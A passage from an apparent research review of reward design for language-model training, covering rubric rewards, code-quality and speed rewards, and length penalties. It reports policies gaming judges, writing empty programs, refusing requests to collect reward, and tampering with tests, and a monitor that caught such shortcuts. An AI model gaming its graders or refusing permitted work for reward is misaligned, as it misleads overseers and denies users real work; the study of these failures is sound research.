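He and colleagues report that this fully addressed the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. In their example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the two criteria added a note after most jokes listing which requirements the joke met, then repeatedly rewrote the set. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped, but it still missed an instruction, because all five jokes involved fruit or vegetables and the teacher had asked for about half.

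RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics, using o3-mini as the judge. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the two criteria, because RIFL also trained a rubric writer on expert examples and a training judge on human verdicts. Training the judge raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. On IFEval, which checks instructions with fixed rules, the model's score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%.

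One comparison changed only the reward. Giving credit for the fraction of criteria met, instead of only for meeting all of them, lowered the AdvancedIF score from 58.1% to 53.6%. But the benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which gave the stricter reward an advantage.

Fixed criteria like these cover only tricks someone has noticed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, another took over almost as quickly as the first had.

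### Writing new criteria during training

A language model could write new criteria during training to catch new ways of gaming the rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from either the original model or the previous step's policy. It is instructed to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turn them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric.

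GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge. The outside tests included GPQA-Diamond, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both have a language model compare whole answers without a rubric, and AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for answer length. The table shows the version that compares the policy with its previous step. The GPQA scores come from separate runs on expert science and mathematics prompts.

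| Rubric in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same extra criteria for all prompts | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria written during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria improved every score over the fixed rubric. Training on the fixed rubric had raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but not the length-adjusted rate, so most of that gain probably reflects longer answers. The new criteria added 8.6 points to the plain rate but only 2.4 to the adjusted rate, where they did no better than adding the same extra criteria to every prompt.

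The instructions may contribute to this, because they let o3-mini assign only positive weights. In an example about a chemical synthesis, only one of 13 new criteria rewards a concise answer. Others require monitoring procedures, a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. In many rubrics, most criteria already check whether an answer includes something, and a method that turns differences between answers into requirements can easily add more of these. Rezaei and colleagues found better answers on several tests, but they don't measure false credit with a reference judge, so it's unclear whether the policy gamed its judge less.

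In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also use criteria that penalize bad behavior. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. For most prompts, a language model writes an initial rubric from what it finds in a web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a prompt from the model being trained and proposes positive criteria for useful new findings and negative criteria for common faults. One such fault is copying source text word for word, which makes the citations look precise.

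To limit the number of criteria, DR Tulu discards any on which all responses score the same, then keeps those with the most varied scores. POW3R similarly favors criteria on which scores differ within the group, an approach that did badly in *Rubric Dropout*. DR Tulu might be protected because its rubric writer, GPT-4.1, sees the latest responses and can add a penalty for whatever trick is causing the variation, provided it recognizes the trick.

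With GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge, reinforcement learning raised the average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All four use human-written or human-checked rubrics, and the model improved on each. These scores compare the policy before and after this stage of training, so the gain includes the effects of everything in the stage, including rewards for format, searching and citations. The gain is good evidence that training with changing rubrics can work, but it can't show how much the changes prevented gaming.

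### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's loopholes before any policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for each prompt.

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, the later training judge, scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the criteria decides whether the defect is real and serious.
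3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

For instance, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks, but the repaired rubric would catch the mistake. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

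Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Unrepaired rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time and repaired ones 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer. The average number of criteria barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

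They then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user queries, with GPT-4.1 judging the results. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Rubric in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | HealthBench-Hard average | HealthBench-Hard communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| Unrepaired | 32.9 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 53.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
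| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 56.3 |

For all three policies, training on the repaired rubrics improved all five qualities that HealthBench-Hard scores, including accuracy, completeness and communication. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, which were not used to write the rubrics or train the policies. This improvement in several qualities on an outside measure is the closest any of these methods comes to restoration.

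The evidence that RubricArmor prevents gaming is weaker, and Yang and colleagues themselves call it indirect. Policies trained on the unrepaired rubrics also beat the original models on average, so there may have been little gaming to prevent. Training lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 queries, at 128 per update), while the untreated medical run in *Rubric Dropout* didn't peak until about step 240. Longer training might expose loopholes that the attacker missed. GPT-4.1 and the training judge are also closely related models, so they may miss the same problems.

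### Checking criteria with a program

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) mainly change how graders apply the criteria when a model answers questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extractor isn't given the image or the correct value, because it might otherwise supply an answer that the response never gave. An LLM judge, also without the image, grades the remaining criteria.

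The researchers audited this system with 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The table shows how often two kinds received false credit.

| Checking method | No final answer | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without the program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Extractor and program, correct values hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Extractor and program, correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The program helped only when the correct values were hidden. All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference between them. Even the best version wrongly gave credit to nearly a fifth of the responses written to fool it, partly because the extractor is itself a language model.

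In training, the full method raised the average on 15 visual benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on final answers alone. Many of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gains are unlikely to be mostly false credit. But they come from the whole system, including its rubrics and a gate on essential criteria. The audit used constructed responses, and the benchmark gains don't show whether trained policies exploited the grader less.

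### Outside checks and costs

Displacement is hard to rule out in most of these experiments. Rezaei et al. and Yang et al. had judges compare whole answers without a rubric, which can reveal faults that no criterion mentions. Yu et al. used benchmark answers. He et al. and Shao et al. relied mainly on rubrics from other sources; one added fixed rules and the other added citation checks.

*Rubric Dropout* uses both a separate judge and separate criteria, so it gives the best evidence here about false credit. But it has no comparison without a rubric. Its treated policies could meet more criteria and still write answers that are longer or contain more mistakes than the original model's.

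The methods also place their costs at different points.

| Method | Work before training | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | None, or grouping similar criteria for block dropout | No extra judge calls |
| RIFL's two added criteria | Noticing the tricks and writing two sentences | Two more criteria to judge per response |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | People wrote about 49,000 starting criteria | Eight comparisons per prompt at each step, merging, and more criteria to judge |
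| DR Tulu | A web search and an initial rubric for most prompts | Writing new criteria for each prompt at each step |
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt | None |
| Robust Rubric Rewards | Training the extractor and judge on 18,251 scored examples | Extracting values and running the program |

RubricArmor repairs rubrics once, and a developer can reuse them in later runs. Writing criteria during training takes more work as the run gets longer, but the criteria can be based on the policy's actual behavior.

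Dropout at moderate rates doesn't seem to slow learning, even though each step uses only part of the rubric. All three 8B science runs peaked near step 200, and in the 8B medical runs, reward on the full training rubric was 97.6% with dropout and 98.0% without it. But dropping about 60% of the criteria in medicine left the late reference score half a point below that of the run without dropout. The researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

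## Rewards for code quality: training experiments and a review of the literature

Code is well suited to experiments with added graders because a test suite can check whether it still works and an analyzer can check it against fixed rules. Research on code quality beyond correctness mostly concerns maintainability, security and speed.

### How graders score code

Analyzers score maintainability mainly by counting faults. For Python, Pylint reports problems such as unused variables and missing documentation. MyPy reports missing or inconsistent type annotations, which are notes in the code about the kind of data a function takes and returns. Other tools compute a complexity score from the number of branches, loops and nested blocks.

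These scores are rough guides to how hard code is to work with. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that across 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity scores added little information beyond the functions' length. LLM judges can also be unreliable. On the CoReEval benchmark, the correlation between their readability scores and human ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

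Security analyzers look for dangerous patterns, such as user text reaching a database command without a safeguard, which can let an attacker run their own commands (SQL injection). Analyzers often disagree. On the same generated code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17%. In a set of Java programs, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities. Attacking the running program is a more direct check, but someone has to write the attacks for each task.

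Running times are noisy, which makes speed harder to measure than it seems. In one set of measurements that the review cites, repeated runs of the same code varied by about 12% in clock time but only 0.03% in the number of processor instructions.

### When an empty program scores best

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first used a reward based only on an analyzer's verdict. The policy learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which received the full reward because code that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

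Their remedy, REAL, is a weighted sum:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

The quality score is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise. The function score is the share of tests the program passes. A program that crashes or doesn't run gets −1 instead.

Even when the reward includes tests, empty code can still score higher than an honest attempt at some weights. Suppose a different analyzer gives partial scores. A working program with some faults scores 0.5 on quality and 1 on function, and an honest attempt that fails every test scores 0.5 on quality and 0 on function. An empty program scores 1 on quality and 0 on function, assuming it avoids the penalty for crashing.

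| Response | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | Gate on tests, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working program, quality 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Empty program | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Failed attempt, quality 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

The working program earns 1 − α/2 and the empty one earns α, so the empty program earns more once α exceeds 2/3. A developer can prevent this by choosing a smaller α, but only on tasks that the policy can solve. On tasks it cannot solve, a failed attempt earns α/2 and the empty program still earns α, so the empty program earns more at any α above 0.

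An analyzer that gives only 0 or 1, like REAL's, makes the problem worse. A working program with a single fault scores 0 on quality and gets a total reward of 1 − α, while the empty program gets α, so the empty program gets the higher reward once α exceeds 1/2. REAL averages the two scores, which sets α to exactly 1/2 and gives both programs the same reward. The penalty for crashing helps if the tests call a function that the empty program lacks, but not if the program contains a stub that accepts the input and returns nothing without raising an error.

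Partial credit for tests makes it easier for an honest attempt to outscore the empty program. A program with quality 0.5 does so if the share of tests it passes is greater than α / (2(1 − α)), which is half the tests at α = 0.5 and an eighth at α = 0.2. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also gives some functional credit for valid syntax, for running successfully and for producing output, so an attempt that prints the wrong answer can earn more functional credit than a program that prints nothing.

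A model can also avoid writing code by refusing the request. *PurpCode* (2025) trained models to write secure code, giving a reward of 1 to responses that passed every check and 0 to all others. The models learned that a response without code always counted as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only to secure responses that contained code. They gave refusals 0.8 because the model needs to refuse malicious requests and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

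This change reduces the incentive to refuse but doesn't remove it. If a policy writes secure code 70% of the time on a type of task, trying earns 0.7 on average and refusing earns 0.8. Refusing earns more whenever the success rate is below 80%, unless another part of the reward penalizes needless refusals.

### Training on tests, quality or both

Yao and colleagues compared tests alone, the analyzer alone and the weighted sum on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Some tasks required database queries that resist SQL injection, and others were programming problems where MyPy checked maintainability. The table shows results for the largest model.

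| Task and reward | Passes all tests | Passes the analyzer | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests alone | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyzer alone | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Weighted sum | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Programming problems, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests alone | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Analyzer alone | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
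| Weighted sum | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training only on passing tests, the most ordinary reward in the field, cut the share of database queries that were secure from 88.2% to 5.9%. Security fell at all three model sizes on the database tasks, but MyPy's type-checking results on the programming problems barely changed.

With the analyzer-only reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the programming problems fell by only 2.5 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while the share of its programs that satisfied MyPy reached 99.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that a capable model can satisfy the analyzer with real code and gains nothing by writing less, whereas a weak model has more to gain from trivial answers.

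The weighted sum did well on both measures, but the same analyzers graded the policy in training and in the evaluation. Yao and colleagues' other comparison has the same weakness. They trained some policies with security tests in place of the analyzer. On a set of security tasks, the analyzer passed 47.0% of the programs from the 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way, against 82.9% for the policy trained with the analyzer. The analyzer-trained policy also passed more of the functional tests (75.6% against 63.4%), which is better evidence because the analyzer doesn't compute that score.

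The MyPy result also covers only part of maintainability. A policy can pass a type checker by annotating every function, even if the functions are badly organized. The copied date module in the booking example would pass if its annotations were consistent.

### What a gate changes and what it leaves open

If a gate gives zero reward to any program that fails a test, an empty program gets zero at any α. On a task the policy can't solve, the empty program then no longer outscores a real attempt, because both get zero.

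The gate on a quality reward has to require working code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) computes a Pylint reward only after confirming that the code parses, because Pylint is unreliable on malformed programs. That check screens out malformed programs, but a stub also parses and could still get a high quality score.

Even with a strict gate, the policy can raise the quality score of programs that pass without improving the code, for instance by splitting functions into fragments to satisfy a complexity metric. The gate also increases the incentive to cheat on the tests, because it makes passing them more valuable. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers passes the gate and may also get a good score from an analyzer.

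In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team rewarded a coding model for passing tests and checked each attempt for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online or tampering with the tests. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts passed the tests using a shortcut. The team then trained with a monitor that reads the model's commands, network requests and edits, and penalizes suspicious ones. The share of attempts that passed using a shortcut fell to 0.6%, and the share that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

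These results include only shortcuts that matched the monitor's patterns, so other cheating may have gone undetected. During training, the team had an LLM agent review recent attempts for new tricks, and added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

### Human readers as an outside check

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, asked people whether a rising analyzer score meant better code. They combined Pylint, MyPy, Bandit and other tools into one library that looks for faults in maintainability, security, reliability and performance. Each fault has a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem, and the score is

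quality = 1 / (1 + total weight of the faults)

One medium-severity fault, with a weight of 2.5, reduces the score from 1 to 0.29. The full reward is 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality.

These weights look risky. A program that works gets 0.5 plus half its quality score. A correctly formatted program that does nothing gets 0.7 if the library finds no fault in it, which is the higher reward whenever the working program's quality score is below 0.4. The policies' average quality scores were well above that, between 0.77 and 0.86 without the quality reward, which may be why no collapse occurred.

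Robeyns and Aitchison used GRPO to train three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. The table shows scores on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality score, without → with | Correctness, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Expert annotators then compared programs from the two Qwen policies without knowing which was which. They preferred the quality-trained policy's program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). In one published example, that policy's program adds type annotations, drops an unused import and handles empty input at the start.

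For the Qwen model, this is good evidence of restored code quality, since people confirmed the improvement and correctness also rose. The quality-trained policy wrote shorter code on average, so padding doesn't explain the preference. But the problems were small, and annotators comparing two snippets see how the code reads without finding out how easy it is to change later.

The OLMo model, the smallest and weakest of the three, lost more than a quarter of its correctness while its total reward rose from 0.410 to 0.631. This is evidence against Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that correctness did not suffer. A loss in the weakest model fits the weighted sum, in which quality is the easiest source of reward on tasks that a model usually fails.

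### Rewarding fast code

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an initially unsuccessful attempt to reward programs for speed as well as correctness. The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained models on programming-contest problems and ranked each correct program's speed against human solutions to the same problem. In their simplest version, a correct program earned more reward the faster it ran. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

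| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Original tests and running time | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Improved tests and running time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |

With the original tests, the running-time reward made almost no difference. Those tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. Timing programs on the same machines that ran the training made the measurements even less reliable. When the researchers reran unchanged code on those machines, its rank among the human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

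The improved tests, which include large inputs that take longer to process, gave the policy a usable signal. Speed improved, but correctness was 3.8 points lower than when the same tests were used for correctness alone.

That loss occurred even though only correct programs could earn the speed reward. Suppose, for example, that a fast correct program earns 0.9, a slow correct one 0.1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.33, so GRPO gives the slow correct program a negative advantage and makes it less probable. If the wrong program gets −1 instead, the average is 0 and the slow program is slightly above it. Gating a quality bonus on correctness therefore protects correctness only if passing the gate earns enough compared with the bonus.

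Chambon and colleagues made several changes to fix these problems:

- They timed programs on a separate group of machines, where other work didn't interfere.
- They compared a program's time on each test with human solutions instead of using the raw time.
- They compared ways of combining correctness and speed, including one that gives −1 to any incorrect program and positive rewards only to correct ones.
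- They used larger training batches, so that random timing errors averaged out, and discarded old measurements.

With the best of these setups, 31.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs were correct and in the fastest half, and 19.1% were in the fastest 30%. Correctness stayed in the same range as with the improved tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model, CWM, improved from 30.7% to 50.4% on the fastest-half measure. On LiveCodeBench problems, which come from a different source, its typical program was faster than the one from the model trained only for correctness in up to 83% of comparisons.

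Correctness and speed can therefore improve together, but the result depends on the method. Some variants with a time limit for each program, based on human solutions, reduced correctness by 17% to 27%. Chambon and colleagues also cite an earlier method, Afterburner, which adds together scores for format, correctness and efficiency. It produced faster code overall, but the share of its programs that were slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

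### Rubrics and judges for code

Analyzers can't tell whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug or only its symptom. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics can help. An LLM agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for the task. The criteria cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the bug report, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and how the program behaves when it runs. Another model, GPT-5, marks each criterion by reading the patch, without running it.

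The researchers used the rubrics to choose among 16 patches for each of 500 real bugs, not to train a policy. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, the chosen patch passed the hidden tests on 54.2% of bugs, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 65.6% for a perfect one. Asking a model directly whether each patch was correct gave 50.2%. Rubrics written without access to the repository did worse than those written with it, by 1.4 points on Qwen3-Coder's patches and 4.0 points on Qwen3-32B's.

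These figures show that the rubrics predict whether patches pass tests. Raghavendra and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics catch problems that tests miss. They took patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 classify the failed criteria in a sample of 100 tasks. It judged 54% of the failures useful, most often because the patch missed the bug's root cause or an unusual case. In the other 46%, it judged that the criterion was redundant, required one particular solution, or conflicted with the task or its tests.

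A developer who used these rubrics as a reward would therefore train the policy partly on arbitrary demands. Even the human-written fixes for the same bugs averaged only 0.82 on rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They lost marks mostly on the scope of the edits, where the rubrics were sometimes more specific than the task required about which files to change. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on the rubrics, and the reward hacking it might cause, to future work.

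The Qwen Team used LLM judges as graders when training models to build websites. Its static judge reads the source code and screenshots, then marks an average of about 26 criteria on function, content, appearance and ease of use. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but when comparing two individual websites, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. GRPO trains models on differences between individual responses, so this agreement rate matters more for training than the correlation.

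Policies trained with static judges as the reward wrote longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised their scores. With an interactive judge, the policy's responses stayed about the same length, and its test scores were higher than with either static judge. In the interactive setup, a language model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge scores recordings of the result together with the code.

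The outside evidence for the interactive judge comes from a simpler form of training, in which the team had a model write four versions of each website, used the judge to select among them, and trained the model on the selected ones. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the model before this training, so the result doesn't show how much a static judge would have helped.

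### How often studies look beyond their target

*Beyond Passing Tests* covers 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 of them (11%) measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, while 84% measured correctness. Of the 124 studies of training methods, 114 measured correctness and 15 measured a quality they were not trying to improve.

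The review counts 737 results, more than the number of studies because some studies tested several techniques. The targeted quality improved in 561 results. Of these, correctness also improved in 257, stayed the same in 51, fell in 27 and varied between settings in 65. The other 161 did not report correctness. Most published successes therefore leave displacement untested, so they can't show whether it is rare.

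Some of the studies looked for false credit and found it. In a user study of a tool called CORE, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL had passed.

### Comparing techniques on an equal budget

Prashank Kadam of the software company Cerby, who wrote the review, also tested techniques directly. Many of them call a model several times for each task. A method that writes a program and revises it three times uses four calls, so comparing it with a single attempt would favor it unfairly. Kadam instead compared it with best-of-*n* sampling that used the same number of calls, in this case the best of four independent attempts. The selection discards attempts that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the one with the lowest severity-weighted count of analyzer warnings.

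The training experiments applied three methods to two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The first was GRPO with a reward, modeled on REAL, that combined passing tests with having no analyzer warnings. The second fine-tuned the models on clean, working programs, and the third fine-tuned them on pairs of better and worse programs. Each trained model also got four attempts per task, so any advantage over best-of-four came from the training.

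The table shows results for the 31B model. Claude Opus 5.5 judged readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5, with a correction for length. The last column shows the share of programs on CWEval, a test-based security benchmark, that both work and resist attacks.

| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
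| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| GRPO, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% |
| Analyzer feedback loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3% |
| Instruction to write good code, best of four | 24.7 | 4.03 | 58.9% |
| Model criticizes and revises its own code | 24.6 | 4.21 | 48.0% |

GRPO removed a third of the warnings that remained after best-of-four sampling, but the judge's rating and the security results hardly changed. Kadam compared each of the three training methods with best-of-four on complexity, the judge's rating and two test-based security benchmarks, for both models. In 21 of these 24 comparisons, the difference was within the margin of error. Two of the others favored training and one favored sampling.

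Training on analyzer warnings therefore mostly improved the analyzers' own counts. It didn't produce empty code, and the independent measures did not generally get worse, so the result is closer to wasted effort than to serious harm. The comparison is also demanding, because best-of-four sampling quadruples the computation for every request, while training is done once. The budget counts only calls made when writing code, not the computation used in training.

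The effect of GRPO on correctness is unclear. On HumanEval+, an old benchmark of short problems, the trained 31B model scored 88.3%, while the original scored 96.1% with one attempt. The 26B model improved from 89.2% to 92.9%. On contest problems published after both models' training data ended, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error, which is about six points, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed.

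The remaining techniques don't change the model's parameters. In the analyzer feedback loop, a model receives up to three warnings at a time and revises its program, and the loop keeps a revision only if the example tests pass and the number of warnings falls. On all four models tested, the loop left far fewer warnings than best-of-four sampling at the same price. But the main judge rated the loop's code lower than the code from sampling on every model, by 0.17 to 0.54 points, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it lower on three of the four. People who rated a sample of the programs found no clear difference. The main judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt on three of the four models.

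Instructing the models to write better code didn't help by itself. With a single attempt, the instruction increased warnings per 1,000 lines for all four models. It appeared to help with four attempts, but that benefit came from the selection step, which best-of-four sampling also uses.

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques, including ten training methods, on the 31B model and compared each with best-of-*n* on the main measure of the quality it targets. Only one technique beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced fewer analyzer warnings than best-of-*n*, but only six produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure.

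The results are more hopeful in a comparison of thirteen current models, where those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer warnings and better security without being asked for either. Their code wasn't noticeably faster, though. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's case in which work on one task helps with another. But the comparison doesn't show that rewarding models for passing tests improves quality, because the companies that make the strongest models may also train them for quality.

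The review's counts depend heavily on language models. Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 records, judged most of the full papers and extracted the results, and Kadam, the only author, reviewed its decisions. An engineer repeated a sample of the work without seeing those decisions. The engineer's decisions matched the review's for 91% of the titles and abstracts and 80% of the full papers, but for only 79% of the judgments about whether a quality had improved or declined. Kadam also excluded 687 papers because no full text was available. The figure of 70 studies could therefore be somewhat off, though only a very large error would mean that checks on other qualities are common.

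The experiments have a related weakness, since Claude Opus 5.5 was both the main judge and one of the models under test. The second judge, from a different company, mostly supported its ratings. The human ratings provide a further check, but the raters were Kadam and Kadam's colleagues.

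## Experiments with penalties on length

A program can count tokens exactly, so a response that earns a smaller length penalty really is shorter. Code quality is harder to grade, since an analyzer can miss bad code and a judge can praise it. If something else gets worse as responses shrink under a length penalty, the cause is displacement, so length penalties provide the cleanest way to study that effect.

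### Why training lengthens responses

A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize extra reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their reasoning models need to reach a correct answer. They took 1,880 correct solutions to math problems from four reasoning models, cut each one off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted every step after the first successful cutoff as redundant. On average, 61% to 93% of steps were redundant, depending on the model and the benchmark. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial solutions, the range was 31% to 60%. These figures probably overstate how many steps are unnecessary, since a model can guess correctly at an early cutoff, and later steps may make its answer more reliable.

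Zhai and colleagues also give a proof that, under such a reward, the best policy has no finite expected length. The theorem is too strong as stated, because a policy that can detect when it has solved the problem can stop there and always be right. But policies often can't detect this reliably. If each attempt has a 50% chance of finding the answer and the policy can't tell whether it has, three attempts succeed 87.5% of the time and four succeed 93.8% of the time. Without a penalty on length, making the fourth attempt therefore always raises the expected reward.

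GRPO's original formula adds to the problem by averaging over the tokens in each response. An advantage of −1 spread over 10,000 tokens discourages each token a tenth as much as it would over 1,000, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, removed this averaging when training its coding model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

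Judges can also reward length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which reward models and GPT-4 favored longer answers, sometimes when the longer answer was wrong. Newer judges vary more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of five judges preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school math problems. One model, built on the older language model DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and only 50% when it was concise. Four others picked the correct solution more often when it was concise.

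*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between an answer's length and the verdict for any of 21 recent judges, though it used only one comparison format. A judge that doesn't favor long answers can still reward them if the rubric does. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, longer answers met more criteria, and conciseness fell sharply.

### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

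The basic penalty applies only to correct answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

With GRPO, choosing a tiny γ doesn't guarantee that correctness will always matter far more than length. Suppose four responses have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and γ is 0.01 per thousand tokens.

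| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All correct, γ ten times smaller | 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Longest one wrong | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0 | +0.60, +0.58, +0.55, −1.73 |

When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences to the same size whatever γ is. The shortest response then gets an advantage greater than +1, which is what a correct answer gets when half the group is wrong. If even one response is wrong, length hardly affects the advantages. The penalty is therefore close to zero on problems the policy sometimes gets wrong and very strong on problems it reliably solves.

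Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this effect in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. When they tried GRPO with a length term, responses shrank so quickly that the model neglected accuracy. They switched to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Cursor also leaves out the division, because dividing gives small differences in behavior too much weight when all attempts are equally correct. Without the division, the advantages in the first row shrink to between +0.015 and −0.015, and reducing γ once again reduces the pressure.

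### Standardizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, found another problem with adding rewards before standardizing them, which is that a response can get no extra credit for earning an additional reward. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, and the first response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both.

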